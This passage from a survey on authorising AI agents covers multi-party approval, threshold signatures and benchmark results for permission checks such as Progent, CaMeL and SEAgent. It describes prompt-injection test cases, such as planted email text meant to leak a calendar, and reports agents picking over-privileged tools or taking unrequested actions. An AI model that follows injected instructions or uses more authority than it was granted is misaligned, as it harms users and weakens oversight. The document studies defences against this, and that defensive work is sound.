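| Ben | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The share changes by 2 − 10 = −8 from Ana's point to Ben's, so the slope is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from Ana's point to *x* = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Ana alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). Each of the eleven possible secrets fits that point with a different slope, so her share gives her no information about which is right. A real scheme uses a prime with more than 70 digits, and an *m*-of-*n* scheme replaces the line with a curve of degree *m* − 1.

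Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key would be convenient but easy to misuse, while requiring all of them to approve every cheque would be safe but inconvenient. He proposes giving each executive a card holding one share of the key. A device would accept any three cards, rebuild the key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. But the device briefly holds the whole key, so someone who tampered with it could keep a copy.

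A threshold signature avoids this, because the signers never assemble the key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method, also known as RFC 9591. An ordinary Schnorr signature includes a number *z* = *r* + *cs*, where *s* is the key, *r* is a fresh random number and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. In the example above, Ana's and Ben's shares give the key as 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Each computer can therefore calculate its own part of *z*:

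```
Ana:  z1 = r1 + c × 2 × 10
Ben:  z2 = r2 − c × 2
Sum:  z  = (r1 + r2) + c × 7      (modulo 11)
```

The sum is the signature that someone with the whole key would have produced, but neither computer has learned the other's share. FROST takes two rounds of messages. In the first, the signers publish commitments to their random numbers. In the second, they send their parts of the signature to a coordinator, which adds them up. Each signer uses two random numbers and ties one of them to the message and the list of signers, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. A dishonest coordinator cannot forge a signature, even with the help of one dishonest manager.

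| Design | Where the whole key exists | Who could act without two managers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval server | On the server, all the time | Whoever controls the server |
| Secret sharing | On the device that rebuilds it, during signing | Whoever tampers with that device |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the signers create their shares jointly | Nobody who has fewer than two shares |

The condition in the last row matters because a trusted dealer who creates the key and splits it sees the whole key and has to be trusted to delete it. FROST is also not designed to resist quantum computers. Because the result looks like one signer's signature, ordinary software can verify it, but the signature does not show which two managers took part, so the company has to log that separately.

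None of these methods checks whether the order is sensible. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". A threshold signature helps only if the recipient verifies signatures, as with cryptocurrency payments or software releases. If the ordering service accepts an API key, the company still needs a server or custodian to hold that key and count the approvals.

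### Errors and absences

Requiring more approvers catches more bad requests but makes it harder to get anything done. If each approver independently does something with probability *p*, the chance that at least *m* of *n* do it is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* approvers from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers miss a bad request and the chance that enough are available. Suppose each misses 10% of bad requests and is available 90% of the time:

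| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Time when the company can act |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 99.1% |

Under 2-of-3, a bad request passes if exactly two approvers miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%). This is nearly triple the rate under 2-of-2, because the requester has more pairs of people to try. In return, the company can act 97.2% of the time instead of 81%. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-2 on both measures, but it takes at least three people's time for every request. Companies therefore tend to reserve approvals for high-impact actions, which is the purpose of the impact score in *Bounded Agents*.

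The 10% figure is only an illustration, since people who see a constant stream of requests may approve far more readily. The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the approvers see the same false description of a bad request, and that they all approve it when this happens. If *q* is the figure in the table, the share of bad requests that pass becomes

0.05 + 0.95*q*.

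This is 5.95% for 2-of-2 and 5.8% for 3-of-5, and even a rule requiring twenty approvers would let through 5%. Halving the chance of a false description would reduce the 2-of-2 figure to about 3.5%, which is lower than any number of extra approvers could achieve. A company that already has two careful approvers should therefore improve the accuracy of what they see before it adds a third.

### Approving one exact order

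An approver's "yes" has to apply to one particular order. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could get approval for a laptop at $1,450 and then change the supplier. The usual remedy is to put the details of the order in a fixed format, calculate a hash *h*, and have each approver sign *h*:

```
h = H(supplier = "Norwood Computers"; item = "laptop, 14-inch";
      quantity = 1; price = 1450 USD; expires = 15:00)
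```

The server recalculates the hash before it places the order and refuses if any detail has changed, as in the custodian protocol from Yu and colleagues. It also refuses after 15:00, and nobody can extend the deadline without changing the hash. The custodian needs only one person's approval, whereas this server must find enough valid signatures on the same *h* from different approvers.

The format labels the quantity and price because, if the software simply joined them, one laptop at $1,450 and eleven at $450 would both become "11450" and have the same hash.

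A manager can't read a hash, so the device must create its display from the same fields that it hashes. If the agent supplies the description separately, the manager could read "one laptop" and sign the hash of an order for ten. In 2025, a false display similarly misled people who approved a transfer at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

Matching the hash doesn't stop the agent from using one approval twice or guarantee that circumstances haven't changed. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a set of rules called EBL-Core that addresses both problems. In their example, a finance team wants to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient named Alice. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500 USDC and has to specify every detail, including the maximum fee, before the decision is made.

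The software then applies two policies. A root policy limits the amount to 10,000 and requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list and that the account has enough money. An operational policy lowers the limit to 9,000 and requires evidence that enough people have approved the transfer. The operational policy can add to the root policy's requirements but cannot remove any. Evidence that is missing, expired, unclear or contradictory doesn't count.

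If every check passes, the software records the decision and the conditions behind it. This record cannot move money by itself. A separate service uses it to issue an execution grant, which permits that transfer once. At the moment of payment, the software repeats the checks and uses up the grant in the same indivisible step as the transfer. If someone has replaced Alice with Bob, or the approvals have expired, the payment fails.

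Wu and colleagues tested a small program that implements these rules. It gave the expected result in all 34 tests of individual decisions and all 15 tests of changed, expired or reused grants. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they issued a revocation and a payment concurrently, and no payment went through after a revocation. The program kept its records in memory and moved no real money, so these tests show that the rules are workable but not how they would perform in a bank.

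The strictness could also be a nuisance in a busy account. The decision includes a version number for the account's state, and any change to that state invalidates the grant. An unrelated payment could therefore force the software to decide again, even if the managers' approvals were still current.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot establish whether "an approval was informed". If someone chose the wrong recipient at the start and two managers approved without checking, the grant will enforce that mistake. The grant also offers no protection if the agent can move the money another way, such as with its own payment key.

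### Who may count as a party

The employee who requested the laptop should not count as an approver of her own request. An agent that uses her account should not count either, because its approval and hers come from the same principal. A purchasing agent that can create sub-agents must not be able to form a quorum from them. An approval system therefore needs a record of who controls each account, since accounts with different names can have the same controller.

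The EU's AI Act requires multi-party authorisation for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Before an organisation acts on an identification from one of these systems, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. They must be natural persons, so another AI system cannot be one of the two. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 December 2027.

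Outside such rules, a company may want to use another agent as an approver, since it is cheap and always available. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the number of checks provides little assurance by itself, because checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. They offer no measurements, but the arithmetic is on their side. If two approvers each miss a fraction *p* of bad requests, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both miss one is

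*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 10%, two independent approvers both miss 1% of bad requests. This rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they always make the same mistakes, because the second approver then catches nothing that the first misses.

Two copies of one model are likely to make correlated mistakes, since wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. Using a different model doesn't solve the problem if both read the same material. The reseller's page that misled the purchasing agent could also mislead the reviewing agent, and a summary written by the purchasing agent could pass on the error even if the reviewing agent never saw the page. A reviewing agent would be more independent if it used another model and saw only the employee's original request and the exact order. A conventional program that compares the price with a catalogue may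 be more independent still, because planted text can't change how it makes the comparison.

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose including an insurer as a party in jobs where an agent must receive a user's money before anyone can check the result. In their example, a user's assistant agent hires another company's agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An underwriter, which assesses the risk and agrees to cover certain losses, asks for a $0.20 premium and requires the other company to deposit $1 as collateral.

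Let *A*, *H* and *U* stand for valid signatures from the assistant, the human user and the underwriter. The rule for releasing the money is

```
ReleaseAuth  = A and (H or U)
ReleaseReady = ReleaseAuth and (CoverageBound or OverrideAck)
```

`CoverageBound` means the underwriter has approved and the user has paid the premium. `OverrideAck` means the user has explicitly agreed to bear the whole risk. Every signature refers to a hash of the agreement, and the amount and destination must match the agreement's terms.

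Hua and colleagues describe `ReleaseAuth` as a 2-of-3 rule in which the assistant is a mandatory signer. It is stricter than ordinary 2-of-3 because the user and the underwriter can't release the money without the assistant. But an attacker who hijacks the assistant already has one of the two signatures, so all the protection depends on the second. That signature may come from the underwriter, in which case a person has approved the premium but not necessarily the release. When a user makes the request without an assistant, either the user's signature or the underwriter's is enough.

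An underwriter that will have to pay for a failure has a reason to check carefully, but this incentive weakens as the collateral grows. In the pricing model Hua and colleagues use for a simulation, the underwriter's exposure falls to zero when the collateral covers the full amount, so approving a bad transfer would cost it nothing. The underwriter also pays only up to an agreed limit, and it has little reason to care about harm outside the policy, such as an agent emailing supplier contracts to a stranger. Its signature is therefore useful evidence about financial risk but can't replace approval from someone who knows what the company wanted to buy.

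### Deadlock and emergency access

Under the 2-of-2 rule in the earlier table, the company can't act 19% of the time. Adding a spare approver reduces deadlocks caused by ordinary absences, but other deadlocks remain. A FROST signer who sends invalid responses can make the signing fail until the coordinator identifies and excludes them. If two of the three managers lose their shares of a secret key, the key is permanently lost. With an approval server, an administrator could appoint new managers, but a dishonest administrator could use the same power to appoint accomplices.

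A deadlocked request should normally expire without changing anything. In the system Hua and colleagues propose, if a job is cancelled before the release, the software returns the collateral and handles the premium as the agreement specifies. If the underwriter refuses cover, the user can still proceed by signing the override. The release then depends only on the user and the user's own assistant, which is close to having a single approver.

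Some emergencies can't wait. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the strength of authorisation has to take account of urgency and the harm that delay could cause. Organisations therefore often keep an emergency account that lets one person bypass the usual approvals. If a fifth of bad requests go through such a route, and its one approver misses 10% of them, a 2-of-2 system lets through

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%,

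the same as 2-of-3. An attacker who can choose the route will always choose the emergency one, which raises the figure to 10%. The company can limit this by restricting what the emergency account can do, alerting the other approvers whenever someone uses it, and making its access expire quickly.

Another approach is to require several people to approve emergency access too. Amazon's cloud backup service, AWS Backup, has offered multi-party approval since 2025 for backups in specially isolated vaults. The company chooses a team of approvers in advance and sets how many must agree. If attackers lock the company out of the account that owns the backups, it can use another account to request access to the vault, which opens once enough of the team approve. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, so an intruder with an administrator's account can't quietly reduce the number required.

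Stopping an agent usually does less harm than letting it act, so it can require fewer approvals. Any one of the three managers could suspend the purchasing agent, while restoring its access would take two. A mistaken suspension would delay some laptops, but a manager could respond to a 3 a.m. alert about 400 downloaded contracts without first finding a colleague.

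## Controlled experiments on agent permissions

Controlled experiments test whether a policy check's rules stop attacks and still let the agent do its job. A proof that the check enforces those rules cannot show this. Researchers give agents set tasks in a simulated office, bank or travel site. They run the tasks with and without the policy check, and with and without a prompt injection in the material the agent reads. They then count successful attacks, completed tasks and legitimate actions the check refuses, and measure the extra time and cost.

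### A test case in AgentDojo

Many of these experiments use a benchmark called AgentDojo. As published, *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking a trip, and 629 security test cases that each combine a task with an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark's four simulated settings as a bank, a travel service, the messaging app Slack, and an office with email, calendars and files.

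In one type of case, a user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. The benchmark inserts an attacker's text into one of the emails, meant to make the agent send the user's calendar to an outside server. When the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the summary reached the team leader and whether the calendar was leaked, so no language model is needed to judge the result.

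Both measurements matter, because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack and complete no tasks. The scoring is also imperfect. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a case in which the user asked for hotel A and the attacker planted a recommendation for hotel B in A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A, but the benchmark recorded a successful attack because the agent's reply quoted the reviews, including hotel B's name.

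The results published with AgentDojo in 2024 are now dated, because they cover the models of that time and attacks that the benchmark's creators called relatively simple. Its tasks are still in use, and so is its baseline, an agent with no policy check. That baseline is realistic, since *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorise each call by default.

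### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy check between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and limits what the agent may pass to it. A rule for the purchasing agent could allow an order only if the quantity is one and the price is at most $1,500. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

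In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list that Alice emailed. A language model writes the first rules from this request alone, and they allow only a search for Alice's email. The tasks turn out to be summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes further rules for reading emails and posting messages.

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise they need approval. Between approvals, the permitted calls can therefore only shrink:

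*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …,

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may fool the model that writes the rules. But the model can only propose the extra permission, which somebody can still refuse.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent also did better than software that tries to detect injected text and a filter that removes whole tools before a task begins. Such a filter can't allow email to finance while blocking email to everyone else.

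In the main tests, the simulated user approved every request for more permissions. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore contributed little to the 1.0% attack success rate. The rate was low mainly because the rules the model wrote seldom allowed what the attacker wanted. Refusing every request lowered attack success further, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

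The 39.9% baseline also depends heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without any policy check and 0.5% with Progent. The proportional reduction is similar, but adding the check would prevent far fewer attacks for a company using the newer model.

### Plans that outside text cannot change

CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a planner that sees only the user's request and sets out how data may move between tools, and an executor that may call tools only along those routes. For the laptop purchase, the planner would set the steps before the agent opened the reseller's page: search the shops, order a suitable model and email the receipt to finance. Another model would then extract the price and product name from the page. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a rule can block an email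 address from the reseller.

A planted line could still supply a false price, but it couldn't add a step that emails the supplier contracts. This design also makes the agent less able to adapt to what it finds. The planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that the agents could not complete a reasonable share of tasks until the researchers added output formats to the tool descriptions.

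*SecureClaw* (2026) compares Progent, CaMeL and its own system on the same AgentDojo cases:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 337 of 629 (53.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 (31.0%) | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 356 of 629 (56.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |

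CaMeL stopped every attack but completed about half as many ordinary tasks as the other two. The researchers had to adapt Progent and CaMeL for their test and had an interest in SecureClaw doing well, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. Attacks on Progent also succeeded nearly four times as often as Shi and colleagues reported, which shows how much such figures can depend on the set-up.

If the 629 cases were independent, zero successful attacks would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. They are not fully independent, because the same tasks and attacks recur in different combinations. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks that falsify data instead of adding instructions succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal setting and 0% of the time against its strictest.

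### Rules about paths between tools

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, developed SEAgent, which records calls and messages as a graph, much as FORGE does. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels, which specify, for example, whether it returns unchecked outside content and how sensitive its actions are. The rules forbid certain paths through the graph. In simplified form, the main one is:

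```
deny   tool A → ... → tool B
if     A returns unchecked content from outside
and    B writes data or executes something
and    B's sensitivity is moderate or high
```

These are mandatory rules, so an agent can't relax them however good its reasons seem.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.1% of the time, ranging from 10.4% in the travel setting to 84.1% in Slack. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own compartment, reduced the overall success rate to 0.8%, and SEAgent reduced it to zero. SEAgent also stopped every attack in another benchmark, InjecAgent, including a group that had succeeded 80% of the time against the unprotected agent.

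The researchers measured the cost to ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools:

| Measure | Tools per task | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls | One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| | Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| | Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged as attacks | One | – | 5.3% | 0% |
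| | Two | – | 18.3% | 0% |
| | Three or more | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Average time | Three or more | 15.5 s | 64.4 s | 12.8 s |

SEAgent gave only two false alarms. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent both. But the public can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an instruction planted in an article reach the same tools.

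The same rule would stop the purchasing agent from reading a reseller's page and then ordering a laptop, even though the employee asked it to. The attack results come from AgentDojo and the false alarms from API-Bank, so they don't show how many of AgentDojo's own tasks the rule would block.

SEAgent also has a memory that carries information from one request to the next. With this memory on, an average of 68.3% of calls were correct, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools the figure fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

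### The smallest permission for a plan

Progent, CaMeL and SEAgent decide which calls to allow. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts one step earlier and calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes an agent needs to carry out its plan.

This is difficult because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available under more than one scope. Suppose a plan needs operations *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and two other operations, another allows *b* and three others, and a third allows *a*, *b* and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation would permit seven operations in total, while the third scope alone would permit five.

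MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost equal to the number of operations it allows, and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

on the condition that every operation in the plan is available under at least one selected scope. The user approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have, and MiniScope checks each call against them while keeping the user's credentials away from the agent.

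To test it, Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked five language models to choose the scopes, and divided the number of operations the models' choices allowed by the number MiniScope's allowed:

| Model | One operation | Several operations in one application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
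| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

When requests involved several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed 47% more operations than MiniScope. Having a model choose the scopes was also slower. A request involving several applications took 4.9 seconds without a permission system, 5.2 with MiniScope and 20.5 with GPT-5, which also added about $0.06 to the cost.

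The comparison used MiniScope's own metric, so no other method could beat it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that a smallest permission may not exist in a useful sense. If one scope lets an agent read every file and another lets it edit a single folder, neither contains the other. Counting the operations each scope allows would rank them, but the scope with fewer operations might still be able to do more harm.

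The calculation also takes the agent's plan as given, so the user has to notice if the plan needs more access than the task does. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use to see how often users would have to make such decisions. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits.

### Matching permissions to the user's words

An authorisation server normally receives the scopes an agent requests but not the user's instructions to the agent. Even those instructions may not set any limits that software could check, as with "triage these tickets", an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

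In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could limit an agent's permissions to those needed for its task. A trusted proxy records the user's request and passes it to the authorisation server. When the agent requests a tool, a model at the server judges whether the task requires it, and the server issues a token covering only the tools the model approves.

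They generated tasks for 352 real tools and had GPT-4o judge both suitable and unsuitable requests. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures, since half the requests in the test were unsuitable:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools refused | Unsuitable tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 1% | 7% |
| Two | 86% | 18% | 10% |
| Three | 72% | 43% | 13% |

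Losing one tool can ruin a whole task, so the refusals matter more than they may appear to. If each of three needed tools independently has a 57% chance of approval, the agent gets all three only 19% of the time. El Helou and colleagues report a false-refusal rate of 78% for three-tool tasks when they combine the decisions.

The wording of the task made a large difference. Tasks in another dataset, Toucan, often spell out each action, and the model refused only 14% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. An employee could therefore get better results by describing every step, but this would remove part of the reason for using an agent. The unsuitable requests were picked at random, so a rogue agent that asked for a plausible extra tool might succeed more often than these requests did.

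### Agents that reach for the stronger tool

Some agents use more authority than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three tools with limited privileges and three with greater privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that can also open email and files.

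The agent gets five turns, and the limited tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all the limited ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The behaviour became more common after limited tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one limited tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

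Most models were especially prone to choosing tools that gave them an administrator's authority or skipped a safety check, and least likely to choose tools that affected more users or systems than necessary. Some of these choices are defensible, since a person who had seen two tools fail might also doubt the third. They are still a reason not to leave an administrator's tool available to an agent for convenience, because the agent is most likely to use it when something has already gone wrong.

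Telling agents which tools are powerful makes them somewhat less likely to choose over-privileged ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that adding this information to the tool descriptions cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format did not. But most models still used the stronger tools after the standard ones failed, so removing those tools is more reliable than labelling them.

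### Rules written by people and by models

A model can write new rules for each request, while people have to anticipate what agents will need. In Shi and colleagues' ASB tests, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time under model-generated rules and never under rules written by people with extra knowledge of the tools.

Most of the model's failures involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could spot such a tool without already knowing which tools to trust. People may therefore have done better mostly because they had that information. A company could also give it to a model, but someone would have to gather it first. When *Agent-Sentry* compared its system with Progent, the researchers first had to inspect the test environments and list what to allow and block.

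People also write bad rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be circumvented, depending on the workaround. Such a list permits any command its author forgot, whereas Progent blocks anything its rules don't allow, so an omission blocks work instead of allowing an attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless warns that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone.

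The experiments put very different prices on these methods:

| Who sets the limits | Experiment | Legitimate work refused |
|---|---|---|
| People write four rules and correct labels suggested by a model | SEAgent on API-Bank | No tasks with one or two tools, 5.1% of tasks with three or more |
| A model judges each requested tool | El Helou and colleagues | 1%, 18% and 43% of needed tools in tasks that require one, two and three |

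The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but the pattern is plausible. Four broad rules seldom interfere with an agent's work because they ignore most of what it does, while a model that judges every tool can be wrong each time. Names can also mislead models. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the commercial models rarely chose too few permissions except for Outlook, where the `Mail.ReadWrite` scope doesn't include everything in `Mail.Read`.

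Progent can combine the two approaches. People set permanent limits for all tasks, and a model writes narrower rules for each request within those limits. This seems the most sensible division of labour, because a mistake by the model can block useful work but can't permit anything the company has forbidden.

### Attackers, long tasks and delegation

Most of these experiments used attacks that were not designed to get around the defence being tested. A determined attacker would study the policy check and adapt the attack to it. Shi and colleagues ran one test with an adapted attack, aimed at users who approve permissions they shouldn't, and report that Progent still reduced attack success substantially.

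*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a test with live human attackers and a $5,000 prize. The attackers tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions while a policy check called the Open Agent Passport examined each tool call. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a strict policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts, and the check took a median of 53 milliseconds. This is useful evidence that persuading a model doesn't get an attacker past a fixed rule. However, Uchibeke works for the company behind the product, and the attack figures don't measure how much legitimate work the strict policy would block.

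The tasks are also short. Those in El Helou and colleagues' test need at most three tools, and ToolPrivBench stops after five turns. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which the agent must revise its plan and sometimes follow helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that ignores all outside instructions would do badly on that benchmark.

Researchers have tested delegation less than attacks on single agents. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a coordinator with six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. But all seven agents worked for the same user under one shared policy, so the researchers did not test whether authority narrows as it passes from one agent to another.

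Ji and colleagues tested a confused-deputy attack between agents only in a case study. A malicious web-browsing agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door, and SEAgent blocked the request because its path began with an unverified agent. In their larger multi-agent test, they measured speed and task completion without applying the security policies.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) examines narrower permissions more directly by training a main agent to choose permissions for its sub-agents. In a case study about a disputed land boundary, the main agent divided the job among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. After training, it gave each one fewer tools and access to less of the workspace, and they still completed the task. One case can't establish how often the training would work.

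Progent's permissions changed partway through tasks, as the agent learned what the job required. But these experiments do not include an employee withdrawing her approval after an agent has queued a message, or two sub-agents drawing on the same $1,500. Both situations are central problems in the formal models in earlier sections.

### Authority that no attack uses

An attack test can show that an agent has permissions its task does not need, but only if the attacks use those permissions. Suppose two purchasing agents resist all 629 attacks in AgentDojo. One has a token for a single order of up to $1,500, and the other has access to the employee's whole account. They get the same security score, but someone who later hijacks the second agent can reach every supplier contract.

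Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that researchers should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what agents actually do. Zhu and colleagues come closer to this by counting the operations that permissions allow. They applied MiniScope to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permission for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its advertised functions only read them.

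These counts describe the connectors as they were in 2025. Deleting an email counts the same as reading one, and the counts don't measure how long access lasts. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the authority an agent can still use after it no longer needs it, and distinguishes this from whether each action was authorised. If the purchasing agent places its order in the first minute of a 15-minute token, it has excess authority for the remaining 14 minutes, even if every call it makes is legitimate.

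Agents can also overstep when no attacker is involved. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and notes that none of the access-control papers in the review addresses this behaviour.

Rashidi's July 2026 review covers 39 papers on the security of coding agents. Six deal with access control and only two with identity and credential delegation. The counts roughly show where researchers have concentrated, though the review's search terms did not include token expiry or approval. PORTICO, one of the systems the review describes, issues time-limited tokens and cancels them as soon as a subtask ends.

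None of the experiments described here measures how a token's lifetime affects the damage a thief can do with it, or compares one approver with two. The tests of AIP and of Wu and colleagues' approval rules do show that software rejects expired or incomplete permissions. Progent's manual mode relies on a single reviewer. The Open Agent Passport's specification includes referral to an approver, but its reference software doesn't yet implement this.

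Researchers could use AgentDojo to test token expiry. They could give agents tokens that last one minute, 15 minutes or an hour, copy the tokens at random moments, and count the operations a thief completes and the tasks that fail because a token expired. A similar test could send the same mixture of good and bad requests to one approver and to two, but the result would depend on how carefully real people read the requests.

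## Studies of people approving agents' requests

Designers who can't predict what an agent will need often have it ask a person. The administrator who sets up the purchasing agent may not foresee that a supplier will want a phone number for the delivery, but the employee can decide when the request arrives. She may also know things that aren't in any rule. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request for details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative.

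Agents can request approval so often that people may stop reading the requests, which security engineers call consent fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings of its coding agent, Claude Code, required approval for every file write and shell command when Anthropic launched an alternative in March 2026.

NIST compares frequent approval requests from agents to an attack on logins. Many companies ask staff to confirm each login on their phones, so an attacker with a stolen password sends repeated requests until the victim taps "approve". Users can develop the same habit when an agent asks too often. The habit may be even harder to break with agents, because most of their requests are legitimate and refusing them delays the work. The log will still list the employee as the approver, even if she didn't read the request.

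*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that time and fatigue affect how closely they monitor an agent. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and that 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

### How agents ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They started with 30 and dropped nine that were out of scope. Of the rest, eight were peer-reviewed papers, 12 were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper. They classified each system by how it handles three stages:

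| Stage | Least user control | Most user control |
|---|---|---|
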